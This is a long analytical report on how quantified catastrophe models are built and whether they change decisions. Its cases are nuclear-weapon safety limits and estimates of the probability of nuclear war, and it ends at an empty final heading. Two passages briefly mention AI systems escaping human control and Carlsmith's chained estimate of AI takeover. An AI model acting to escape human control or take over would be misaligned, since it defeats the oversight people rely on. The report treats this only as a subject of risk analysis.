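# Do quantified catastrophe models change what decision makers do?

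## What a catastrophe model is and how its influence can be judged

A catastrophe model estimates the probability, the size, or both, of a rare and very large loss. Analysts have built such models for nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics, accidents in pathogen laboratories and, more recently, AI systems that escape human control. The models range from large computer simulations to calculations that multiply three or four numbers. Analysts give the results to governments, funders and companies, usually hoping for a response such as a bigger budget or a new rule.

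An estimate's accuracy does not determine whether decision makers respond to it. A crude estimate can help change a budget while a careful one goes unread for years. Judging an estimate's influence therefore requires some knowledge of how analysts produce it and a way to tell whether it changed a decision or only accompanied one.

### The questions behind a risk estimate

The usual definition of risk comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? An analyst answers them by listing scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole set of these triplets, written (s, p, x).

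*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, adds a fourth question, which is what period the risk covers. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance of war per century is a small risk by most standards, but a 1 per cent chance per year, if it stays constant, compounds to about 63 per cent over a century.

Much of the difficulty starts with the list of scenarios. The committee sorted the paths to nuclear war into seven classes (preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorized and misinformed) and warned that an analyst who leaves out a foreseeable class will underestimate the risk. Kaplan and Garrick had already responded to critics of reactor safety studies who worried about scenarios that nobody had thought of. They added a category called "other" and estimated its probability too,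 using the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This includes unforeseen scenarios in the calculation, but somebody still has to choose their probability.

Many analysts then reduce the list to a single figure, the expected annual loss, by multiplying each event's probability per year by its loss and adding up the products. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, expresses it in euros per year; where the loss is lives, the unit is deaths per year. The figure is convenient for comparing a hazard with an annual budget, but Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a risk-averse decision maker gives the extremes more weight than an average does.

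### Where the numbers come from

The simplest estimates come from observed frequency. If a hazard has struck often enough, an analyst divides the number of past events by the years of record. Researchers have done this for asteroid impacts and volcanic super-eruptions. Where the record holds only small events, they assume that event sizes follow a mathematical curve and extend it to large events.

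Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give an example of how estimating risk by counting past events can go wrong. If asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 per year, a 100-year record has about a two in three chance of containing no strikes, in which case a plain count would put the risk at zero. Data on near misses can partly correct this error, but nothing can correct for the absence of events that would have left no one to record them.

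Probabilistic risk assessment splits an accident into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. The method developed around nuclear power, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored much of that work. NRC staff count the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 as its first full-scope use. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the procedure. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. Then they work out which combinations of further failures would turn each initiating event into the outcome, add up the probabilities of those combinations, and multiply the sum by that event's frequency.

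In an invented example, a dangerous installation has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an initiating event. Two safeguards are meant to prevent that event from becoming a disaster, and each fails 1 time in 10. If both fail, 1 million people die. If the safeguards fail independently, the probability of disaster is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000 per year. The expected annual loss is 1 million deaths divided by 10,000, or 100 deaths per year.

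Suppose that both safeguards draw on the same power supply. Each still fails 1 time in 10, so testing them separately would not reveal the link. But if the second fails half the time when the first has failed, the probability of disaster rises to 1 in 2,000 per year and the expected annual loss to 500 deaths. If they always fail together, the second safeguard adds no protection, the probability is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the expected annual loss is 1,000 deaths. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5 per cent if the safeguards fail independently and nearly 5 per cent if they always fail together.

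In all three versions, the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B *given* A. Engineers call the shared power supply a common cause. In its reviews of equipment problems at power plants, the NRC has found that a higher potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the added risk. Dependence between steps is much harder to measure outside engineering, but people still multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, estimated the probability of AI takeover, meaning an irreversible loss of control to AI systems against human wishes, by multiplying a chain of probabilities.

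When data are lacking, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. According to the National Academies, it is often all that analysts have for some of the risks of nuclear war. Kaplan and Garrick explained what such a probability means with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An expert who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

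How experts are questioned matters a good deal. In the Delphi technique, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, panel members answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the members may then revise their answers. Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, but nobody can test an expert's record on extinctions. Even the best forecasters of ordinary world events lose much of their advantage on questions more than twelve months ahead.

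Beard and colleagues describe a small elicitation by David Manheim, who asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through the properties such a disease would need. All but one then gave useful answers, with a fair degree of consensus. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

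### How good the methods are, and what the estimates are for

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They also rated each method, on a scale from Very Low to High, for its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups and its utility for policy and communication. The ratings are informal judgements. A selection of them:

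| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (maps of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Averages of expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
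| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method does well on everything, and the easiest ones to apply tend to be the weakest. Beard and colleagues also noticed that better estimates are not always better received. Media and policymakers can respond warmly to one famous academic's guess, and people seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few experts as to a large, properly hedged one. If so, the numbers that reach decision makers may not be the best available.

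An estimate may also be useful without being accurate. Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three purposes for estimates in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. Prediction requires an accurate probability, because someone will weigh the cost of a measure against its expected benefit. Setting priorities requires only knowing which of two catastrophes is more likely. Coordination between groups may require only a bound that everyone accepts.

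They also distinguish between use "in context", where the estimate helps to assign resources to the risk itself, and use "out of context", where it serves another purpose, such as raising awareness. The economist Nicholas Stern, for example, used a probability of human extinction to help set a discount rate, the rate at which an analysis marks down future costs and benefits. Problems arise when people use a figure for a purpose it wasn't made for. Policymakers and journalists add to these problems by reducing a range to a single figure, such as the midpoint or one of the ends.

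### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar, studied how governments use research. Three of the categories associated with her work are enough to describe the influence of catastrophe models. In instrumental use, a model's estimate directly changes a particular decision. In conceptual use, it changes how people think about a problem without settling a particular decision. In symbolic use, people cite it to support a position they have already taken. Weiss called this last category "tactical"; the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives "political" and "symbolic" as other names for it.

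The invented installation can illustrate all three kinds of use. The use is instrumental if a regulator orders a separate power supply because the probability of disaster was estimated at 1 in 1,000. It is conceptual if officials elsewhere read the analysis and start to ask what else shares a power supply. It is symbolic if a minister who has wanted to close the installation for years quotes the figure in a speech.

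*The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces the distinction between instrumental and conceptual use to Robert Rich and the idea of symbolic use to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977. Knorr had in mind officials who cite data to support decisions made on other grounds, and officials who announce a study to look busy while postponing action. Weiss counted seven meanings of research use in a 1979 paper, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*.

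In that paper, Weiss was pessimistic about instrumental use. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to settle policy, because this requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive on time, and no strong opposing political interests. The studies that did have direct effects mostly influenced "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions".

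The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) broadly agrees and names the exceptions, such as the census, whose results determine seats in Congress by formula. It also discusses Weiss's fourth category, imposed use, in which a mandate requires officials to apply research, and suggests this may be a variant of instrumental use. A mandate that only requires officials to produce an estimate is weaker, because they don't have to act on it.

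If the same pattern holds for catastrophe models, instrumental use should appear mainly in narrow technical decisions and in cases where someone has tied an action to a number in advance.

### Four tests of influence

The same four tests apply to every case, from nuclear accidents to AI laboratories. One is citation, meaning whether the law, budget, rule or company policy that records the decision cites the number. Citations are easy to find, but it is also easy to infer too much from them. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss observed that officials cite studies because they believe this strengthens their case, and that a study offering the one right answer often becomes ammunition for one side. A citation proves that the decision makers, or their staff, knew of the number.

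A stricter test requires the action to come after the number and to match it in scope. If an analysis of the invented installation identifies the shared power supply as the problem and the government then pays for evacuation drills, the timing fits, but the drills do not address the power supply.

An accident, a scare or a lobbying campaign may explain the action just as well as the estimate does. This problem is especially likely with catastrophe estimates, because the same scare can lead decision makers to commission a study and to fund a remedy. In that case the study comes before the funding but doesn't cause it.

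The last test is whether a tenfold change in the estimate would have changed the action. Suppose that a regulator closes any installation with a probability of disaster above 1 in 5,000 per year. The invented installation would stay open at 1 in 10,000 and close at 1 in 1,000, so the estimate would determine the action. If the government would have bought the same drills at either figure, it may have needed a reason to worry, but the size of the estimate didn't affect its decision. A tenfold difference is modest in this field. Changing the assumption about the power supply was enough to move the invented estimate that far, and Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the same laboratory risk, from the same simple model, that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

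This test can undervalue a good analysis. When a safeguard is very cheap, a sensible official would buy it at either figure, but the calculation may be what showed that it was worth buying. In that case, the relevant evidence is whether officials compared the cost with the benefit.

A number that passes all four tests has had instrumental use. A number has had symbolic use if people cited it to support a position they held before it existed. Conceptual use is the hardest to establish, and the evidence for it is usually a change in what officials discuss or study rather than a decision that depends on the number. Different offices can use the same number in different ways, so a reviewer has to specify both the decision and the type of use when judging its influence.

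### Limits of the method

The categories overlap. In a 1978 review quoted by Alkin and King, Pelz pointed out that evidence confirming an official's own choice has a conceptual use, and that the same evidence has a symbolic use once the official shows it to a legislative committee. The National Research Council doubts that users themselves could distinguish the categories sharply. Some decisions also leave no document to check. Weiss described choices that "accrete" from small steps in many offices until people look back and see that they have decided something. The citation test misses these decisions, so it probably undercounts conceptual use.

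A handful of cases cannot show how often catastrophe models influence decisions. These cases are on record partly because the estimates or the decisions became famous, so they leave out forgotten estimates and the routine calculations that settle small matters inside an agency. Some evidence is also classified, including the full report from the second phase of the National Academies' study of nuclear risk, which covers the role of risk analysis in US security strategy.

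No one can observe what a government would have done without the number. The tests for rival causes and for a tenfold change are ways of reasoning about what would have happened, and two careful people could read the same documents and disagree. Also, as Beard and colleagues note, people who take an estimate seriously may reduce the risk it describes, and the estimate can then look like a false alarm years later.

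## Numeric limits on accidental nuclear detonation

An accidental nuclear detonation is a narrower problem than most catastrophes that analysts model, because it has to start inside a designed machine. Engineers can take the weapon apart, test its parts and decide what probability of failure to accept. The US weapons programme has tried to specify that probability since the 1950s. A better-known limit supposedly dates from the Second World War and concerns a much larger accident, the ignition of the atmosphere.

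### Compton's three in a million

In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled a few physicists at Berkeley discussing in 1942 whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make heavy hydrogen fuse. Edward Teller asked whether it could also fuse the nitrogen in the air. Robert Oppenheimer, alarmed, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found such a reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

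The number appeared in print 17 years later, in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had exceeded about three in one million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower and the work went on.

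If this account were accurate, it would be a near-perfect example of instrumental use. Compton would have set a threshold in advance, obtained an estimate and acted on it, and an estimate ten times higher would have ended the project. But nobody has produced the calculation behind the estimate.

The closest document is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to a mass of heated air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. Where the physics was uncertain, they made the more dangerous assumption. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor" and found it disquieting that the ratio shrank as the air got hotter. But reaching the temperatures that worried them would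 have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that scale another effect would remove energy from the reaction.

A safety factor of 2 means that the air loses energy twice as fast as it gains it. Converting that factor into a probability requires a judgment about how likely the physics is to be wrong. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 from which to derive Compton's figure. Kent also asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary. Bethe thought it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

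It is disputed whether Compton gave the figure at all. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give it, because he never corrected an article that described him as gambling with the planet. In his 2000 remark, Bethe also assumed that the figure was Compton's, which doesn't quite fit what he wrote in 1976. But Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, which makes it hard to believe that a calculated probability decided anything.

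The figure did have an effect later. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a federal weapons official asked the Livermore laboratory to re-examine the problem. Livermore's director reported the results in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The laboratory simulated a 375-megaton energy source in air, with reaction rates set well above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the source's energy, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". People still cite the figure, sometimes inaccurately (Horgan gives it as one in three million), and those who want AI laboratories to calculate a similar limit now use it as a precedent.

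### The RAND study and the coded locks

By the late 1950s the military was spreading thousands of weapons across bases, aircraft and allied countries, and analysts had begun to worry about who might set one off. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958), a memorandum for the Air Force think tank RAND, proposed putting locks on the weapons. It also proposed wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has gone through the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a launch.

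The accident record available to analysts included no accidental nuclear explosion. A short clean record is weak evidence of safety, especially when the number of opportunities for an explosion keeps growing. Suppose that crews have handled weapons 10,000 times without a nuclear explosion, and that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 each time. Analysts could not use that record to distinguish the risk from zero, yet if the military plans another 100,000 operations, the chance of at least one explosion is about 63 per cent. An official does not need to know the actual rate to see that locks are worth considering.

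The strongest claim for the study's influence comes from Iklé, whose recollections appear in a blog post, Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). Iklé recalled recommending coded locks and a rule that two people always be in charge of critical controls. RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon, where General Curtis LeMay heard of the work and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

For the locks, at least, other evidence fits this badly. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives RAND no role. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. According to Stevens, an engineer there invented a switch that only a coded series of pulses could operate. In 1960 Sandia staff described it to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos, who then toured NATO bases with members of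 Congress's atomic energy committee. The visitors were worried about who really had custody of American weapons in Europe, and Agnew saw that the switch could help. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for US weapons committed to NATO, and the weapons programme received an extra $23 million for the work. Elliott, in a paper written at MIT, likewise attributes most control devices to political concerns, such as deployment in countries that might become unstable.

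The armed services were also unenthusiastic about the locks. Some of the 1961 committees that studied them thought guards and fences were enough, and the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. A former launch officer, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?*, recalled that Strategic Air Command, which LeMay had led until 1957, set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and still had them that way in the 1970s.

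Sandia had already developed the sensors for a missile warhead by 1958, and in 1959 it was running a multimillion-dollar programme to fit them to every warhead bound for Europe. That leaves the two-person rule, whose link to the study rests mainly on Iklé's own testimony. Iklé may well have sharpened a discussion that was under way, but the evidence does not tie any decision to a probability in the memorandum.

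### What Walske's figures meant

Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* describes one early attempt to justify the probabilities in weapon specifications. The argument was that the expected number of Americans killed each year by accidental detonations should be comparable to the number killed by hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. By the mid-1960s a typical specification allowed a 1 in a million chance that failing components would set off a nuclear explosion during storage, transport, handling and maintenance.

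Nobody had written down what the million referred to. It could have meant a million weapons, a million years or a million accidents. Stevens records that Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), noticed the problem in 1967. He calculated that if the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about 1 in 100, which no politician could defend. The Sandia engineers he consulted said they had meant 1 in a million per weapon *per accident*.

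Walske kept the engineers' figure for accidents and asked how much lower the figure for ordinary conditions should be. The discussion led to a figure of 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Across 10,000 weapons, this gives a national risk of 1 in 100,000, which seemed politically tolerable. The limit therefore came from working backwards from a judgement about the whole stockpile, rather than from failure data.

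Walske sent the new standards to the AEC on 14 March 1968, for inclusion in the specifications of future weapons. For warheads they read:

| Situation | Highest allowed probability of premature nuclear detonation | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch, normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion | Warhead lifetime |
| Before launch, abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million | Warhead exposure or accident |
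| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | Not specified |

The limits cover component malfunctions in a weapon that has received no arming signal, so they do not address a rogue crew. They also apply only to nuclear explosions. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, and the conventional explosive in its four hydrogen bombs detonated, scattering plutonium over the sea ice. If those bombs had exactly met the new standard, the chance of a nuclear explosion in the crash would have been at most about 4 in a million, but the contamination would have been just as bad.

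Thule and the 1966 crash at Palomares, Spain, are rival explanations for the new standards. They help explain why people were willing to act, but not why the limits took the values they did. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017), a set of slides on how Sandia came to have an independent safety organization, puts Palomares directly before the Walske letter. But Walske was already discussing the figures with Sandia in 1967, before Thule.

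### Turning a limit into a design

Engineers can't confirm a probability as low as 1 in a million by testing, because to be 95 per cent confident of it they would have to put about 3 million weapons through simulated accidents without a failure. For 1 in a billion, they would need about 3 billion trials. They can show that a switch fails less than 1 time in 1,000 with about 3,000 trials and no failures. Two such switches in series give a probability of 1 in a million only if they fail independently, and a fire or crash tends to damage everything in the weapon at once.

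Sandia responded with a design approach that became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Engineers enclose the parts that fire the detonators in an "exclusion region", behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through "strong links", switches rugged enough to stay open through a severe accident. One strong link closes only when it receives a unique signal, a pattern that damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia manager, had pressed for a unique signal because existing devices responded to a plain 28-volt current, which a short circuit in an aircraft could supply. A second strong link responds to something different, such as the weapon's motion in flight, so one fault is unlikely to close both.

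A hot enough fire will defeat any switch, so heat could make all of a weapon's strong-link switches fail together. Engineers therefore add a "weak link", a part the weapon needs in order to fire, such as a capacitor, and place it where it will heat up along with the strong links. The weak link fails at a lower temperature, which disables the weapon before the switches become unreliable.

Some of these ideas were older than the limits. A Sandia article on the state of design in 1967 already recommended unique arming signals, two separately supplied signals and components that work only in a fixed order. There was also internal pressure from Tom Brumleve, a staff member whom Walske consulted. In a memorandum titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", he had pointed out that many more people worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. Managers recalled the memorandum, yet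 in 1968 Sandia set up a group for weapon design safety and began work on a "super-safe" bomb. From then on, its designers had a stated figure to meet.

If the limit had been 1 in 100,000 per accident, designers would probably still have used two switches, because a single switch had a proven failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would have let them use one. The limit mattered because it was strict enough to force designers to combine independent safeguards, and its exact value mattered less.

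### More than two decades for the older weapons

Walske's standards applied to future designs, and thousands of existing weapons stayed in service. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, most of the aircraft-delivered weapons then in the stockpile had been designed for long storage in bunkers and brief transport. Since the early 1960s, however, the military had kept many of them on alert, loaded on aircraft.

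In the autumn of 1974, six years after the letter, Sandia formally questioned the safety of these weapons in what insiders called the Fowler letter, signed by vice president Glenn Fowler. The two responsible agencies then conducted a joint safety study in 1975 and 1976, and Sandia began its own campaign for improvements in 1977. The B61-5 bomb, the first weapon with the new safety hardware, entered the stockpile around the same time.

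The limit governed what Sandia built, but the Air Force could still decide how to use the weapons. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried the B61-5 in Europe could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead chose to turn a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood alert without one of their two safeguards. On the illustrative figures above, that raises the risk of nuclear detonation in an accident from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

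Another dispute began in 1988 over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that bombers carried. The Defense Secretary took the missile off alert bombers in June 1990. That December a panel of the House Armed Services Committee, led by the physicist Sidney Drell, published a review of weapon safety. By then, 22 years after Walske's letter, only about half of the stockpile had the new safety architecture, and the rest was waiting for modernization or retirement.

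There was a case for delay. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 paper by an advocacy group, argued that upgrades to weapon safety bought several orders of magnitude less safety per dollar than other federal spending. That comparison relies on the expected annual loss, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome could reject it. Walske had told the AEC that he expected the new standards to add nothing to the development time or cost of new weapons, but for a weapon already in service, the same level of safety meant paying for a retrofit or giving up the weapon.

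### Why the limit could bind

The US government owned every weapon, and the military specified what the laboratories built. Walske's committee could add a numeric limit to those specifications, and the government could refuse a design that did not meet it. The event was also well defined. It depended on whether certain components passed power to the detonators, and engineers could test this by crushing, burning and electrifying those components. None of this is true of the chance of war, which depends on the decisions of rival governments and cannot be tested in a laboratory.

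The Walske criteria were used instrumentally in designing new US nuclear weapons after 1968. For weapons already in service, their use was mainly conceptual for many years, because critics inside Sandia could cite them as a standard but the criteria did not require anyone to retrofit or retire those weapons. Iklé's study probably had conceptual use in the debate over locks and two-person control. Compton's three-in-a-million estimate has no documented use in the decision to build or test the bomb, and its later use has been mostly symbolic.

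## Estimates of the probability of nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so analysts have to estimate its probability from the decades without one, the record of crises and false alarms, and the recollections of participants. Since 2008, researchers have used three methods to turn this material into probabilities: a chain of steps, a fault tree and a survey.

### A chain from crisis to war

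Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, searched for an estimate of how often nuclear deterrence (each side's threat to retaliate) would fail and found none. He published a first attempt at one in March 2008. To make the problem manageable for one person, he considered only wars that grow out of a crisis over Cuba.

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained to Stanford students how to estimate the annual probability that a crisis like the Cuban one leads to full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have started such a crisis: the placing of US missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and US plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6 per cent per year. One of the three led to a real crisis, in 1962, so he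 multiplied by a third to get 2 per cent per year. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that first use grows into full-scale war also at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of full-scale war of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent per year.

Only the 2 per cent figure comes from counting events. Hellman based the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use on what President Kennedy and his advisers said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy thought the odds of war were between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops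 on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons.

That is a good reason to think Bundy was wrong about 1962, but a weaker reason to exclude 1 per cent as an estimate for a future crisis between governments that have studied 1962. Including that estimate would lower the bottom of the range from 0.02 to 0.002 per cent per year.

Hellman called the range a lower bound because wars can also start in other places. Even its low end is 200 times the yearly rate of catastrophic failure he cited for a modern nuclear power plant. But the range is certain to be a lower bound only if the Cuban figures are not too high.

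By 2020 Hellman preferred a simpler way to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he argued that 10 per cent per year is almost surely too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would then be less than 1 in 500. He thought 0.1 per cent seemed too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves about 1 per cent per year, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

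The absence of nuclear war supports the first half of this argument much better than the second. The chance of going sixty years without one is about 55 per cent if the risk is 1 per cent per year and about 94 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the record slightly favours the lower figure. Hellman's case against 0.1 per cent rests on the near misses and on an informal poll of about 1,000 people. Most of them agreed with him, but this only shows that they found his view plausible.

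In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent per year.

### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled one path to war in more detail. In an inadvertent war, US or Russian leaders wrongly conclude that an attack is under way and launch missiles in response.

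US operators assess missile warnings in stages. When one set of sensors shows a possible attack, they call a "missile display conference". If a different kind of sensor confirms it, they call a "threat assessment conference". If they are then highly confident in the warning, they call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles arrive. The fault tree by Barrett and colleagues follows the same order. An inadvertent war requires a false alarm, a failure to dismiss it and a decision to launch, and they combined the three as in a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor.

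They took the rate of alarms from public US records for 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 display conferences a year and only a handful of threat assessments in total. They assumed that these rates had not changed much since and that Russia's system works in roughly the same way. For the chance of a US-Russian crisis, when leaders would be more likely to believe an alarm, they used Hellman's 2 per cent per year as the most likely value, so their estimate is not independent of his.

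Some steps toward nuclear war, such as a leader ordering a launch because of a false alarm, have never happened. To estimate their probability, Barrett and colleagues used a Bayesian formula that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the alarms that passed without a launch. The average probability is 1 in 12 after 10 harmless alarms and 1 in 102 after 100, so the estimate depends heavily on how many past alarms the analyst counts as real opportunities for disaster. If false alarms are rarer, the estimated risk falls proportionally less than the alarm rate, because there is less evidence that officers dismiss them.

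Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median annual probability of nuclear war was 0.9 per cent and the mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a 350-fold range. When they assumed that leaders would never act on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. They advised readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

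The same model can compare remedies. A missile from a submarine close to the coast may leave a leader almost no time to decide, so one option is to keep submarines far from the other country's shores. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent per year when both countries did this credibly. It fell to 0.5 per cent when both countries instead kept their forces at lowered alert half the time, without revealing when. An official can use this result to choose between the two options without accepting the 0.9 per cent estimate, since many errors in the alarm rate would affect both options in a similar way.

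### A survey of experts and forecasters

For its 2024 report, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters" (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Both groups expected a package of six policies, including better crisis communications, to cut the risk by half or more.

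Spread evenly over about 21 years, those answers come to roughly 0.24 and 0.05 per cent per year.

| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02 to 0.5 per cent |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9 per cent; 0.02 to 7 per cent |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3 to 3 per cent |
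| Specialists, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.24 per cent |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05 per cent |

These estimates are hard to reconcile. The median for false alarms alone is almost four times the specialists' estimate for catastrophic nuclear war from all causes. The estimates cover different events, since a launch need not kill 10 million people, but a launch at a rival superpower mistakenly believed to have attacked probably would. The forecasters may know something that the model leaves out, such as leaders' reluctance to believe a warning. They may also be too confident about a date so far ahead.

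### Looking for an effect on policy

Beliefs about the risk of war affect policy. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, notes that arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in arsenals both depend on the judgement that deterrence is unreliable, and that people usually reach that judgement by intuition. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same 2021 book, wrote that people formulating US nuclear strategy had not yet seriously considered this kind of analysis.

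The US defence act for fiscal 2020 illustrates how little the estimates constrained Congress. One section ordered a study of the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Another, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *FY2020 NDAA Reports or Studies*, ordered a study of no-first-use, a policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. But according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a third barred lowering the alert level of US land-based missiles or cutting their number below 400. For those missiles, the ban ruled out one of the two remedies that Barrett and colleagues had modelled. Members who voted for the ban may have believed that lower alert would tempt an attacker. The provisions do not show whether anyone weighed that danger against the danger of a false alarm.

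The clearest effect of Hellman's work is the risk study. In 2008 he proposed that scientific and engineering bodies estimate the failure rate of deterrence. That June he began talking with Scouras, then chief scientist of an office in the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Scouras writes that the proposal "ultimately led to" the study. This is the account of an insider who later sat on the study's committee.

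Hellman's range probably mattered less than his observation that nobody had produced one. If the range had been ten times lower, he could still have said the risk was 20 to 500 times that of a power plant, and the case for a study would have been much the same.

### The committee's answer

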